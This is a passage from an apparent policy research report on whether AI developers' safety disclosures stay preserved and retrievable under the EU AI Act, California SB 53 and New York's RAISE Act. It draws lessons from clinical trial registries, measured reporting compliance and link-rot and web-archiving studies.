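The transparency chapter contains the clearest rule on superseded text now in force in any of the three places. Signatories must update their "Model Documentation" when the facts change, including when they update the model, and keep previous versions until 10 years after the model went on the market. They must also protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". This should help prevent accidental overwriting, but a company could still deliberately alter its own copy, and the chapter does not require it to deposit a hash with anyone else.

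Model Documentation is a technical file that the company keeps and, unlike a system card, mostly does not publish. Some of the information is for companies that build products on the model, and some is only for regulators, who have to request it and state a legal basis and purpose. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the file. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this chapter if they meet the Act's conditions, unless the model has systemic risk.

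When the AI Office requests information from the file, signatories provide it "in its most up-to-date form". An official who made a routine request in 2031 could therefore receive the 2031 version, even though the company still had the 2026 version. The AI Office may also request additional information that it needs for its work. I'd guess that this is enough to obtain an old version, but the official would have to know to ask for it. Companies that build on the model also receive only the latest documentation.

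The safety and security chapter comes closer to covering the documents that auditors usually want. Signatories must adopt a safety framework, keep it updated and notify the AI Office of it. Zhu notes that the EU rules also call for an explanation of revisions. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report on its risks and safeguards, and keep that report up to date. One report can cover several models if assessing one makes no sense without the others.

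Signatories keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This is twice as long as California and New York require for redacted material, and the records cover much more. The AI Office should also have copies of the frameworks and Model Reports that companies have submitted. The Code doesn't set how long the Office keeps them, because its duties apply to the companies that sign it.

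For the public, signatories commit to publishing only summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "as necessary". According to the overview, that means when a summary is needed to reduce risks, with an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". So an outsider in Europe may never have had a right to read the full framework, even on the day it took effect.

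A California developer has to publish its framework, with any permitted redactions, but may delete that text once it has a new one. Signatories of the EU Code have to keep much better records for longer, but may show the public very little of them. A researcher who later wants the exact text that a developer published in 2026 may therefore be unable to get it under either set of rules.

The EU rules began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could not enforce them by requesting information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls until a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The developer of a model like Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, might therefore write some of the required documentation two years after the release, and keeping that documentation until 2035 would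 not show what the developer had written down in 2025.

The possible fines in the EU are much larger than in the United States. When the Commission's powers began in August 2026, The Next Web reported a maximum of 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A high maximum has little effect if regulators rarely use it, as the US law on reporting clinical trials has shown.

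### A request in 2031

Suppose that in September 2031 a university researcher studying the release of Claude Fable 5 needs the original system card of 9 June 2026 and version 1.2 of the compliance framework. Both documents will be more than five years old by then.

California's SB 53 applied on the release date. Anthropic could supply both documents if it still had them, but the law would not require it to have kept either one. If Anthropic had redacted parts of the framework when it published it in June 2026, its duty to keep the redacted parts would probably have expired in June or July 2031, a couple of months before the request. Even before that duty expired, the researcher could not have demanded the redacted parts. The law would not have required developers to send a copy to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General could sue for a penalty.

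New York's amended act would help even less, because it was not in force when Anthropic released Fable 5. A researcher studying a model from 2027 would be in about the same position under New York's law as under California's, unless New York had by then decided to collect frameworks. The amended act also bars private lawsuits over violations.

If the original RAISE Act had stayed in place and covered the release, Anthropic would have had to keep the framework, with its revision dates, until at least five years after it stopped deploying the model. The Attorney General should also have had a copy of the public version, which the researcher could have requested. But the act's publication and retention rules applied to the protocol and the tests, so they might not have preserved the card.

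In the EU, the outcome depends on which documents the researcher would accept. If Anthropic had followed the Code for Fable 5, it would still have earlier versions of its Model Documentation in 2031, along with ten years of safety records. The AI Office should also have received a framework and a Model Report. None of these is necessarily the same as the public card of 9 June, and the Model Report might be more detailed or organised differently.

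The researcher would have no right under the Code to see them. Officials who receive the Model Documentation must respect the Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets and other business information. The researcher could file a general request for Commission documents, but I expect it would be refused or produce a heavily redacted copy. Realistically, the best outcome would be for the AI Office to compare the versions itself and publish what it found.

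So the researcher would have to rely on people who had no legal duty to help. Anthropic might still have the old card online, but the researcher would need to find a launch-day link to it. The Internet Archive or a private collector might have saved the framework before Anthropic withdrew it. The researcher would also have a good chance of finding version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, since Anthropic voluntarily keeps old versions online.

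Large companies rarely throw away important documents, and one that destroyed evidence after it expected a lawsuit could be in serious trouble. A court can usually order a company to produce the documents it has, but not a file it lawfully deleted in 2028. Court orders also help people who already have a case, but people often have to read the old documents to find out whether they have one, and a researcher may not want to sue anyone.

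The American rules may not last until 2031. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove even the five-year rule. The table compares the rules as of December 2026, except that it shows New York's amended act as it will apply from January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
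| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules for systemic risk |
| Public at release | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, as necessary |
| After a revision | New framework and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Same as California | Updated documents for the AI Office, with an explanation of changes to the framework |
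| What developers must keep | Redacted information, for 5 years | Redacted information, for 5 years | Earlier Model Documentation and safety records, for 10 years |
| Who holds the records | Developer | Developer; the state may start collecting frameworks | Developer, with frameworks and Model Reports also given to the AI Office |
| Must old versions stay online? | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
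| Researcher's right in 2031 to the release-day texts from June 2026 | None | None; the release came before the act took effect | None |

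## Clinical trial registries: missing results and recorded changes

California's law on AI safety disclosures sets a deadline for each transparency report but does not require anyone to keep a public list of reports due. Medical research has had such lists for years. A clinical trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a trial before they start it and later post the results. Because the entry comes first, anyone can look up which finished trials still lack results.

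Registering a trial does not ensure that its results are reported on time. In three large checks of US and European registries, between 36% and 50% of the trials with results due had not reported any. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for system cards, because there is no agreed list of the cards that should exist.

### How a registry makes a gap visible

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry and the largest in the world, gives each trial a permanent number, such as NCT03785340 for a trial by the drug company Ocugen. The number stays the same when the sponsor edits the entry. The sponsor is the person or organisation that starts a trial and is legally responsible for reporting it.

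The sponsor also enters a primary completion date, the day the last participant is examined for the trial's main outcome. Under a 2007 US law, the results of many trials are due on the registry within a year of that date. If the last examination was on 1 March 2024, the results were due by 1 March 2025. From the next day, a simple program could list the trial as overdue if no results had been posted, without anyone asking the sponsor.

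Readers can't tell from a website of voluntary reports whether any are missing. OpenAI's index of system cards, for example, lists the cards OpenAI has published. If the company released a model without a card, the index would look no less complete.

Sponsors can edit their entries at any time, often for good reasons such as slow recruitment, and the registry keeps the earlier versions. Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2014) note in *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* that the registry records any change to a trial's main outcome after registration. The history of an entry therefore serves the same purpose as a complete set of dated files, and the sponsor does not have to write a changelog.

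### How many trials report on time

For its first decade, compliance with the 2007 law was hard to check because people disagreed about which trials it covered. The US government settled this in a detailed rule that took effect in 2017, and the first trial results under the rule were due in January 2018.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) measured compliance for every trial they could identify as due to report results. They downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019. Their main analysis uses the copy from 16 September 2019, which contained 316,342 trials. They removed trials the law didn't cover, trials not yet due and 666 trials with official permission to report late, which left 4,209.

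Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%) and at any time for 2,686 (63.8%). The remaining 1,523 had no results. Many of the late sponsors were not very late, since the median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit.

Companies were more likely than universities and other non-commercial sponsors to report on time, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate of any group, at 31.4%.

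The researchers gave sponsors the benefit of the doubt by excluding trials when missing data made it unclear whether results were due. They could rely on the remaining entries because US law makes sponsors responsible for their accuracy, so a sponsor that appears late because it entered the wrong date has still broken the law.

Reporting was worse in Europe. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined the European Union's registry of medicine trials in January 2018. European Commission guidelines required sponsors to post results within 12 months of a trial's end, and the deadline for clearing the backlog had passed in December 2016.

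Sponsors had reported results for 3,601 (49.5%) of the 7,274 trials with results due. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68.1% of their trials, compared with 11.0% for non-commercial sponsors. More experienced sponsors also seemed more likely to report. Results were available for 77.9% of trials in the quarter whose sponsors ran the most trials, compared with 18.4% in the quarter whose sponsors ran the fewest.

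The study also found that of the 11,531 trials sponsors had marked as finished in every country, 3,392 (29%) had no completion date, so nobody could tell whether their results were due. One entry gave a completion date in 2041. A sponsor could keep a trial off the overdue list, deliberately or not, by leaving the date blank. A registry could prevent this by treating a finished trial without a date as overdue.

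Europe has since moved to a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), under a law that came into force in 2022. Bruckner reports in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that, of the first 234 trials with results due, 116 had them on time, 20 had them late and 98 had no substantive results.

| Registry and date of data | Trials due | Results on time | Results at any time |
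|---|---|---|---|
| EU Clinical Trials Register, January 2018 | 7,274 | Not measured | 49.5% |
| ClinicalTrials.gov, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| CTIS, 2026 | 234 | 49.6% | 58.1% |

Bruckner's team also opened the files and found that 47 supposed results documents left out data for some primary outcomes, the number of participants, or both. In some cases they could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. A registry that only checks whether a file exists would have counted all 47 as reported.

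### Ten notices and no fines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, enforces the American law by first sending a sponsor a private warning called a Pre-Notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the agency can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance. According to FDA slides, a sponsor that still hasn't corrected the violation after 30 days faces fines of up to $10,000 a day. At that rate, a year of fines would total about $3.65 million, more than three times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's AI law.

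The FDA has hardly used these powers. Its page *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists eight notices since April 2021 and no fines. The agency sent two more notices in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*). Four of the ten notices appear to date from 2026, which would make it the year with the most notices so far.

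On 30 March 2026, the agency made a broader effort, sending messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. The messages asked for voluntary compliance before the agency considered further action.

TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) contrasts that estimate with an independent tracker's 21.5%. TranspariMED, a campaign group that Bruckner founded, blames the wording of the law, which requires officials to search the files on each trial to decide whether the law covers it. It is hard to tell which figure is better. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA did not disclose the period it had examined, or how many of the trials tested drugs and how many tested devices.

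TranspariMED had suggested that the FDA send mass reminders and expects them to bring in hundreds of missing results. But the law professor Christopher Morten worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to start imposing fines. When TranspariMED last updated its article, in November 2026, the FDA had still not fined anyone.

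### Whether trackers or penalties changed behaviour

Researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute have used the registries to build public trackers that name each sponsor and its overdue trials. They built *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* to cover the US law because, in their words, "The FDA are not publicly tracking compliance." It shows how many days overdue each trial is, ranks the sponsors, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with the fines it has collected. The institute updates a similar site for the EU register every month so that sponsors who improve can see their progress in public.

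There is little evidence that the US tracker at first made sponsors more likely to report results on time. DeVito and colleagues had opened their method to public review in February 2018, but the share of trials complying with the law stopped rising that July and was still flat in September 2019. DeVito and colleagues blamed weak enforcement for the poor compliance and suggested that publicly auditing each sponsor might help until regulators acted.

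Reporting seems to have improved over the longer term. In September 2019, 36.2% of trials due to report results had not done so, and TranspariMED cites a figure of 21.5% for 2026. If both figures come from the same tracker, as seems likely, the missing share has fallen by about two-fifths, with no fines issued in that time.

But some of that fall would have happened even if sponsors had not changed their behaviour. In September 2019, no trial under the new rule was more than about 20 months overdue. By 2026, sponsors of the oldest trials had been given more than eight years to catch up, and every late report lowers the missing share. Testing whether behaviour changed would require comparing the share reported within one year for trials that finished in different years.

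In Europe, direct contact from regulators seems to have done more to get results reported. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* reports that six national regulators began to chase sponsors about past trials. TranspariMED called their efforts "remarkably successful", while four other agencies appeared to do little or nothing. Neither RAPS nor TranspariMED describes a controlled comparison, and TranspariMED had campaigned for this approach. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also considers that earlier measures increased reporting on the old system. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) promises direct email reminders for the new system, monitoring by country, and public counts of trials with results by the end of the year.

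Any improvement may also be limited to the trials that regulators count. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raises the concern that universities were focusing on the minority of their trials covered by the EU rules and neglecting the rest. If a register of AI documents covered only system cards, developers might likewise publish those on time and neglect their other reports.

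The evidence on penalties is thinner because regulators have rarely used them. When the FDA had issued only five notices, the campaign group UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines) found that they had been "highly successful in yielding compliance". The agency's list shows a response letter for six of the first eight cases, dated about three and a half to ten months after the notice. So a formal notice to a named sponsor probably works, but ten notices are too few to do much about thousands of trials.

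Europe's new law lets national regulators punish sponsors, but about half of the first results still missed the deadline. This may be partly because sponsors were learning a new system, and they may also doubt that anyone will punish them. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* reports that sanctions are likely to be slow and complex, and that regulators may make limited use of them.

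The FDA has never imposed a fine under this law, so none of this shows that fines fail. It does suggest that a large maximum fine achieves little by itself, and that a regulator with a list of overdue documents can get results with little effort by writing to the people responsible. The California Attorney General could do the same for transparency reports, but would first need a list of the overdue ones.

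### Changes that only the history reveals

A registry can also show whether researchers changed their plans. Before a trial starts, the sponsor registers its primary outcome, the main measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked. Registering it in advance matters because a trial usually measures many things, and some will look good by chance.

Suppose a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the treatment has no effect on any of them. With the usual significance threshold, each outcome has a 5% chance of looking like a success. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If researchers could choose their primary outcome after seeing the data, they could often make a useless treatment look effective.

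The COMPare project at Oxford checked new trials in leading medical journals against their registered outcomes and wrote to the journals about the discrepancies. But a check against a single version of the registry entry can miss a change, because the sponsor may have edited the entry too.

In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) examined 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017 and later published. A program retrieved every past version of each registry entry, and two reviewers compared the primary outcomes at four points: the start of the trial, its completion, the publication of results, and the latest version. For a random sample of 292 trials, reviewers also compared the latest entry with the published article.

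They counted a change as major if the researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. Moving a measurement from 24 to 48 hours counted as minor.

| Where the primary outcome changed | Trials examined | Any change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between versions of the registry entry | 1,746 | 23% | 8% |
| Between the latest entry and the article | 292 | 41% | 18% |
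| At any of these points | 292 | 55% | 23% |
| Only in the history, as the latest entry and the article agree | 292 | 14% | 4% |

The last row is the strongest argument for keeping old versions. In 41 of the 292 trials, a reader who compared the article with the current entry would have found no discrepancy and might have concluded that the researchers had kept to their plan. The change was major in 13 of those trials.

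In 36 of the 1,746 trials, the sponsor made a major change to the registered primary outcome after the results were published. These sponsors may just have been tidying up old entries, but the edits could also remove a discrepancy that readers ought to see.

Only two of the 161 sampled trials with any change had a published article that reported it. AI developers disclosed a larger share, clearly identifying about a third of the material changes to their safety frameworks, according to Zhu. The comparison is loose, because a developer's changelog exists to describe changes and a journal article does not. But it suggests that people also fail to disclose changes in a much older field, where reporting guidelines recommend doing so.

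An earlier study, *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, found similar problems in prominent journals. It examined 123 published trials with recorded changes to their registry entries. The changes were major in 31 trials, most often involving the outcomes or the planned number of participants.

Holst and colleagues' figures for changes within the registry are more reliable than those involving articles. Their reviewers agreed well when comparing two versions of an entry (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately when comparing an entry with an article (0.46). Articles often don't make clear which outcome was primary, whereas a registry has a field for it. An AI developer could likewise make its risk thresholds easier to compare later by recording them in fixed fields instead of somewhere in a long PDF.

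A version history is useful only if people consult it. Holst and colleagues found that most earlier studies of outcome changes had either checked a single version of the registry entry or not reported which version they used. They warn that the histories are often not easy to access, so a regulator that keeps old versions should make them easy to find and compare.

### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

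Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable AI model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card two weeks later.

Google had made relevant promises three times. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the safety evaluations it had conducted. It accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 countries that October and made further commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A spokesperson told the reporters on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but they were still missing on 9 April.

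Google later published a card, but the article can only establish that none existed on 9 April. An auditor who wants to know how long customers went without one has to find the date it was published elsewhere. A current copy may not provide it, since the date on that copy could be the date of a revision.

A register of expected disclosures would list the documents that each model release requires, with a due date for each. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it might have looked like this, if the card had been due on release:

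| Date | Entry for the model card | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, late March 2025 | Card due; no file received | Missing |
| 2 April | Google's statement that documents are "forthcoming" | Overdue |
| 9 April | No file received | About two weeks overdue |
| Day of publication | First version of the card, with its date and file | Published late, with the number of days |
| Any later revision | New version added beside the first | Published late; revised |

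A disclosure published late should keep the word "late" in its final status. If a register changed "missing" to "published" and deleted the earlier entry, later readers would not know the disclosure had ever been missing. The US trial tracker avoids this by listing "Reported" and "Reported (late)" separately.

The condition about the due date matters. According to Nolan and Kahn, Google said in its commitments what it would publish, but not within how many days. The reporters could therefore call the missing card an "apparent violation", while Google could answer that the card was on its way. California's deadline for transparency reports now removes most of that ambiguity for the developers it covers.

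The same register would show whether Google was unusual. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the product was first released. With entries for every developer, readers could compare the delays, and companies that published on time would get credit. At present, finding these delays depends on a journalist noticing that a document is missing.

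The register would also need a minimum standard for what counts as a card, given the empty results files in Europe. Nolan and Kahn report that critics found Meta's safety report for its Llama 4 models too short and lacking in detail. The register's maintainers could at least check that each card includes basics such as the model's exact name, the tests and their results. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a similar approach in medicine, where a public dashboard scores hospitals on seven practices.

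Outsiders could start such a register without a new law. The trial trackers processed hundreds of thousands of entries, while only a dozen or so companies publish safety frameworks for advanced models. Their public releases are easy to notice, so one or two people could probably keep the register up to date. It could not cover models that companies use only internally, because outsiders would not know when to start counting.

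### Where trials and AI models differ

Because a trial ends, the law can set a reporting deadline twelve months after its primary completion date. An AI model has a release date but may change many times afterwards, so a register would need an entry for each model snapshot. A register with a single entry for deepseek-chat, for example, would have missed nine of the ten occasions on which a safety report might have been due.

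Even that would not cover gradual changes, such as OpenAI's continuous training of the GPT-5 router, because there is no obvious day from which to count a deadline. Regular reports, such as Anthropic's risk reports, suit such changes better. The register could record two kinds of due date, one set by a snapshot's release and the other by the calendar.

Somebody also has to decide which changes count as a new release. A similar decision has been hard in medicine, where the US government took ten years to spell out which trials its law covered, and officials still struggle to apply it. California leaves the decision largely to each developer. A cruder rule could require an entry whenever a developer announces a new model name or snapshot. This would include some trivial updates, but outsiders could apply the rule without seeing the company's files.

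Timing is a bigger problem for detecting selective reporting. Researchers register which outcomes a trial will measure before they have results. If an AI developer first registered a model on release day, it would already know how the tests had gone and could leave out the embarrassing ones. The register would show that the card arrived on time, but readers couldn't tell that the card omitted a test.

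Developers would probably resist registering every model before training, because that would tell competitors what they were building. A compromise would be to deposit the list of planned tests privately and publish it when the model is released. Safety frameworks already provide some of this information. For example, xAI set a numerical limit on lying, which in effect registered an outcome and a threshold in advance.

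Trial results are also easier to standardise than AI test results. Every sponsor using the EU register is asked to report results for all planned outcomes, the participants' characteristics and any serious side effects. AI developers use different tests and replace old ones as models improve. A register can show whether a card is late or lacks a section on hacking, but it can't easily show whether one company's hacking tests were as demanding as another's. A fixed list of required tests would make comparison easier, but it would soon go out of date and might encourage developers to train for those tests.

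Competing registers could cause confusion. *Reliability of Trial Information Across Registries for Trials With Multiple Registrations* compared the entries for 197 trials that appeared in more than one registry. The recorded status matched for only 90 of them, and the primary outcome clearly differed for 25. If California, New York and the European Union each kept its own register of AI disclosures, the same model could be "released" in one and "in testing" in another. If the registers used the same permanent number for each model, an auditor could at least find all its entries and see where they differ.

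## Link rot: how published pages disappear or change

Most AI safety disclosures are published at ordinary web addresses, which don't automatically keep earlier versions as clinical trial registries do. An auditor who needs a disclosure five years later will often start from a link in a news article, a court filing or another system card.

Link rot, one of two ways a link can fail, occurs when the address no longer returns the page. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published a blog post titled "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", but old links to it now lead to an error message.

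With content drift, the address still works but returns something different from what the author cited. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, give the example of a 2009 Supreme Court opinion that cited the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's website for a count of stations. The organisation updates that page without dating the changes, so a reader who finds a different number can't tell whether the justice made a mistake or the page changed.

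Drift is harder for an auditor to notice than a missing page, because a plausible page gives no error message to prompt a search for another copy. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) points out that a reader cannot tell from the page itself whether it has changed. When Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework, the new file had the right company, title and version number.

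Software that checks links by their status codes can miss pages that have changed or been replaced. A web server sends a status code with each page, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". *SemLink* (2026), a paper on automated link checking, explains that a page whose content has changed still returns 200, as do many advertising pages on abandoned domains and some badly configured error pages.

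### How quickly pages vanish

Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) measured link rot for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, in *When Online Content Disappears*. They sampled about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and tried to open all of them, just under a million, in October and November 2023. By then, 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 8% of those from 2023, which Common Crawl had collected only about six months earlier.

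These figures are probably too low. The researchers counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes, and they did not try to measure drift. They also sampled pages from Common Crawl, so the study misses many pages that vanish within days of publication, before the crawler finds them.

The ten-year figure gives a rough idea of the risk to a document with many links. Suppose pages disappear at a constant rate, and 62% are left after ten years:

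- yearly survival = 0.62^(1/10) ≈ 0.953, a loss of about 4.7% a year
- half-life = 10 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.62 ≈ 14.5 years
- survival over five years = 0.62^(5/10) ≈ 0.787

If a report cites 20 pages and each independently has a 78.7% chance of lasting five years, the chance that all 20 last is 0.787^20, or about 0.8%. On average, about four would be gone.

Both assumptions are wrong, though. Pew's own data show much heavier early losses than a constant rate would produce:

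| Year of the sample | Approximate age when checked | Gone at a constant 4.7% a year | Actually gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 months | 2% | 8% |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 7% | 15% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 11% | 22% |
| 2020 | 3.5 years | 15% | 27% |
| 2018 | 5.5 years | 23% | 31% |

With 31% of pages gone after about five years, the chance that all 20 survive falls from 0.8% to less than 0.1%. These figures need some caution because each row covers a different set of pages, not one set followed over time. Of the pages from 2017, 26% were gone, a smaller share than for 2018 even though the 2017 pages were older.

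*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), by Old Dominion University's WS-DL research group, examined 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive had saved between 1996 and 2021. About 65% no longer worked by 2023. Most had stopped working within a few years, though some of the oldest sites were still running.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) found even faster turnover on German university websites, where about 27% of addresses dropped out each year between 2013 and 2021. Some of those pages may still have been online at addresses the sites no longer linked to. Even so, a preservation scheme that waits a year before saving anything will lose a good share of the material.

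The second assumption, that pages disappear independently, fails because pages on the same site often disappear together. Of the pages Pew studied, a quarter were gone; 16% were missing from sites that still worked, and 9% were on sites that had stopped working entirely.

A site can also break all its old links at once without closing. When the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved to its own domain in 2001, every link to its documents on the United Nations site then led to the tribunal's homepage.

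An audit of one developer will normally cite many pages from that developer's site, so a single redesign or takeover could remove all of them. By comparison, if a report cites 20 pages on 20 unrelated sites and each has a 25% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing all of them is about one in a trillion.

Social media posts can disappear even faster. Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly 5 million posts on X, then called Twitter, in the spring of 2023. By mid-June, 18% were no longer public, and half of those had disappeared within six days. Anthropic's reasons for the silent safeguard on Fable 5 are in posts on X, which could also disappear, though a large company's account is safer than most.

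### Changed pages in court opinions and research articles

Measuring drift takes more work than counting error messages, because someone has to compare the current page with the one the author saw. In June 2013 Zittrain and his colleagues collected all 555 web links in US Supreme Court opinions since 1996. A status check found that 353 still loaded normally. Research assistants then judged whether each of those pages contained what the footnote described.

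"Perma: Scoping and Addressing the Problem of Link and Reference Rot in Legal Citations" reports that only 277 of 555 links in US Supreme Court opinions still led to the material cited, so half had failed. (The paper gives the failure rate as 49.9%, but in its own table that is the share of links that still worked.) An earlier study of Supreme Court links, which counted only those that returned error pages, found that 29% had failed.

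Of the 76 pages that loaded without the cited material, 32 redirected elsewhere and 29 were error pages that returned a success code. The assistants classed only five as updated. They probably missed some updates, since they had the footnote but no copy of the original page. If a developer had changed one threshold in a long document, a check like this would catch the change only if the footnote mentioned the threshold.

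The same paper is better known for finding that more than 70% of links in three Harvard law journals had failed. That figure looks too high. In the Human Rights Journal, for example, 60% of links returned a page and 64% of those pages had the cited material. That is about 38% of all links, but the paper reports 29.9%.

This seems to be because the researchers checked extra links that returned error codes, to get enough of each kind, and did not adjust for this afterwards. With the adjustment, about 62% of that journal's links had failed, and about 56% of the links in the other two.

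*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) extracted more than a million web links from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012, leaving out links to other journal articles. It reported that one in five articles suffered from "reference rot", its term for link rot and drift together. Among articles that contained the kind of links studied, the proportion was seven in ten.

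An article counted as affected if at least one of its links was dead or had no archived copy from within two weeks of publication. Missing archived copies accounted for most of the affected articles. Of the 7,836 articles from 2004 on arXiv, a site for research papers, that contained web links, 2,281 had a dead link and 4,946 had a link without a timely copy. The "seven in ten" figure therefore mainly measures how often nobody can prove what a page used to contain. That is close to the problem an auditor faces, but many of those pages may have been online and unchanged.

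Jones and colleagues measured drift directly for the same links. For each link, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy made before the article's publication and the first copy made after it. If the two copies had identical text on four measures of similarity, they assumed the article's author had seen that text. In August 2015, they compared the archived text with the live page.

| What the researchers could establish | Links | Share of all links |
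|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,059,742 | 100% |
| An archive listed at least one copy, from any date | 907,854 | 86% |
| Usable copies from both before and after publication | 680,136 | 64% |
| Those two copies had the same text | 313,591 | 30% |
| The page was also still online and comparable | 241,091 | 23% |
| The live page still had the same text | 57,026 | 5% |

Of the 241,091 pages that could be compared, 76% had changed. Any difference in the text counted as a change, even a new menu item. Among pages cited in 2012, only about 25% were identical three years later, but 60% to 70% were still very similar. About a third of all links pointed to homepages, which people expect to change.

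The 76% drift figure is therefore too pessimistic for a system card, which is a specific document and often a PDF. But the method left out pages that changed around the publication date, and those were probably the most likely to change again.

Jones and colleagues compare their 76% with the 50% for the Supreme Court, but the Supreme Court figure includes dead links. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a closer comparison, a study of links in academic theses that found link rot in 23% and drift in about 50%.

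### How web archives capture a page, and what they miss

A web archive collects pages with a crawler, a program that requests a page and stores what the server returns and the date. The crawler then follows the page's links to find more pages. A reader can enter an address and a date to see the archive's copy closest to that date. Many archives share a protocol called Memento, so one request can search all of them. Some archives also let people save a page immediately, for example with the Internet Archive's Save Page Now.

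The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked how much of Pew's data the Wayback Machine had saved. Of 5.4 million addresses, including pages cited on Wikipedia and pages from news and government sites, 26% were dead. The archive had copies of most of these (16% of all addresses) but not of the rest (about 10%). Another 18% were still online but not archived, so they would be lost if their owners took them down.

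The archive did worse with the oldest pages, with copies of only about 38% of the dead pages from 2013. (It rescued roughly 15% of all pages from that year, according to the body of the post. The "15% of dead pages" in the opening summary is an error.) The archive's near-perfect results for the last three years are an artefact, because it had added recent data from Common Crawl, where Pew found the pages.

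The larger problem for an auditor is that the Internet Archive counted any copy from any date without checking its contents. In Jones and colleagues' figures, archives had some copy for 86% of links but a provably correct one for only 30%.

An auditor can use the same before-and-after method. If copies from 1 June and 20 June match, the page very probably had the same text on 9 June. If they differ, the auditor learns only that the text changed during those 19 days.

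A short-lived version of a page can easily appear and disappear between two archive captures. OpenAI's original GPT-5.5 system card, for example, was online for about a day. A crawler that visited weekly would have had about a one in seven chance of capturing it, and one that visited monthly about one in thirty. Crawlers visit popular sites more often, but archiving a document whose release date is known should not depend on chance.

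Crawlers also miss some pages entirely. The study of German universities estimated that each crawl captured about 46% of the pages it could in principle have reached. The crawls covered only about 150 institutions, and each crawl stopped after about 100 million records.

The Internet Archive lists other obstacles to archiving, including login pages, paywalls, sites that block automated visitors, and pages that depend heavily on scripts. The server may first send an almost empty file for a scripted page, and the scripts then load the text, so a simple crawler stores only the almost empty file. A document portal that requires visitors to log in or request access can keep a crawler out.

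Zhu could recover fourteen framework documents from the Internet Archive but none of the withdrawn versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, possibly because Anthropic hosts it on a portal. A plain link to a PDF would be much easier to archive.

Even a good capture can differ from the original. Jones and colleagues had to strip out banners and code that archives had inserted. The words should be the same, but a hash of the capture as displayed won't match a hash of the page the developer published.

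### Perma.cc and copies made on purpose

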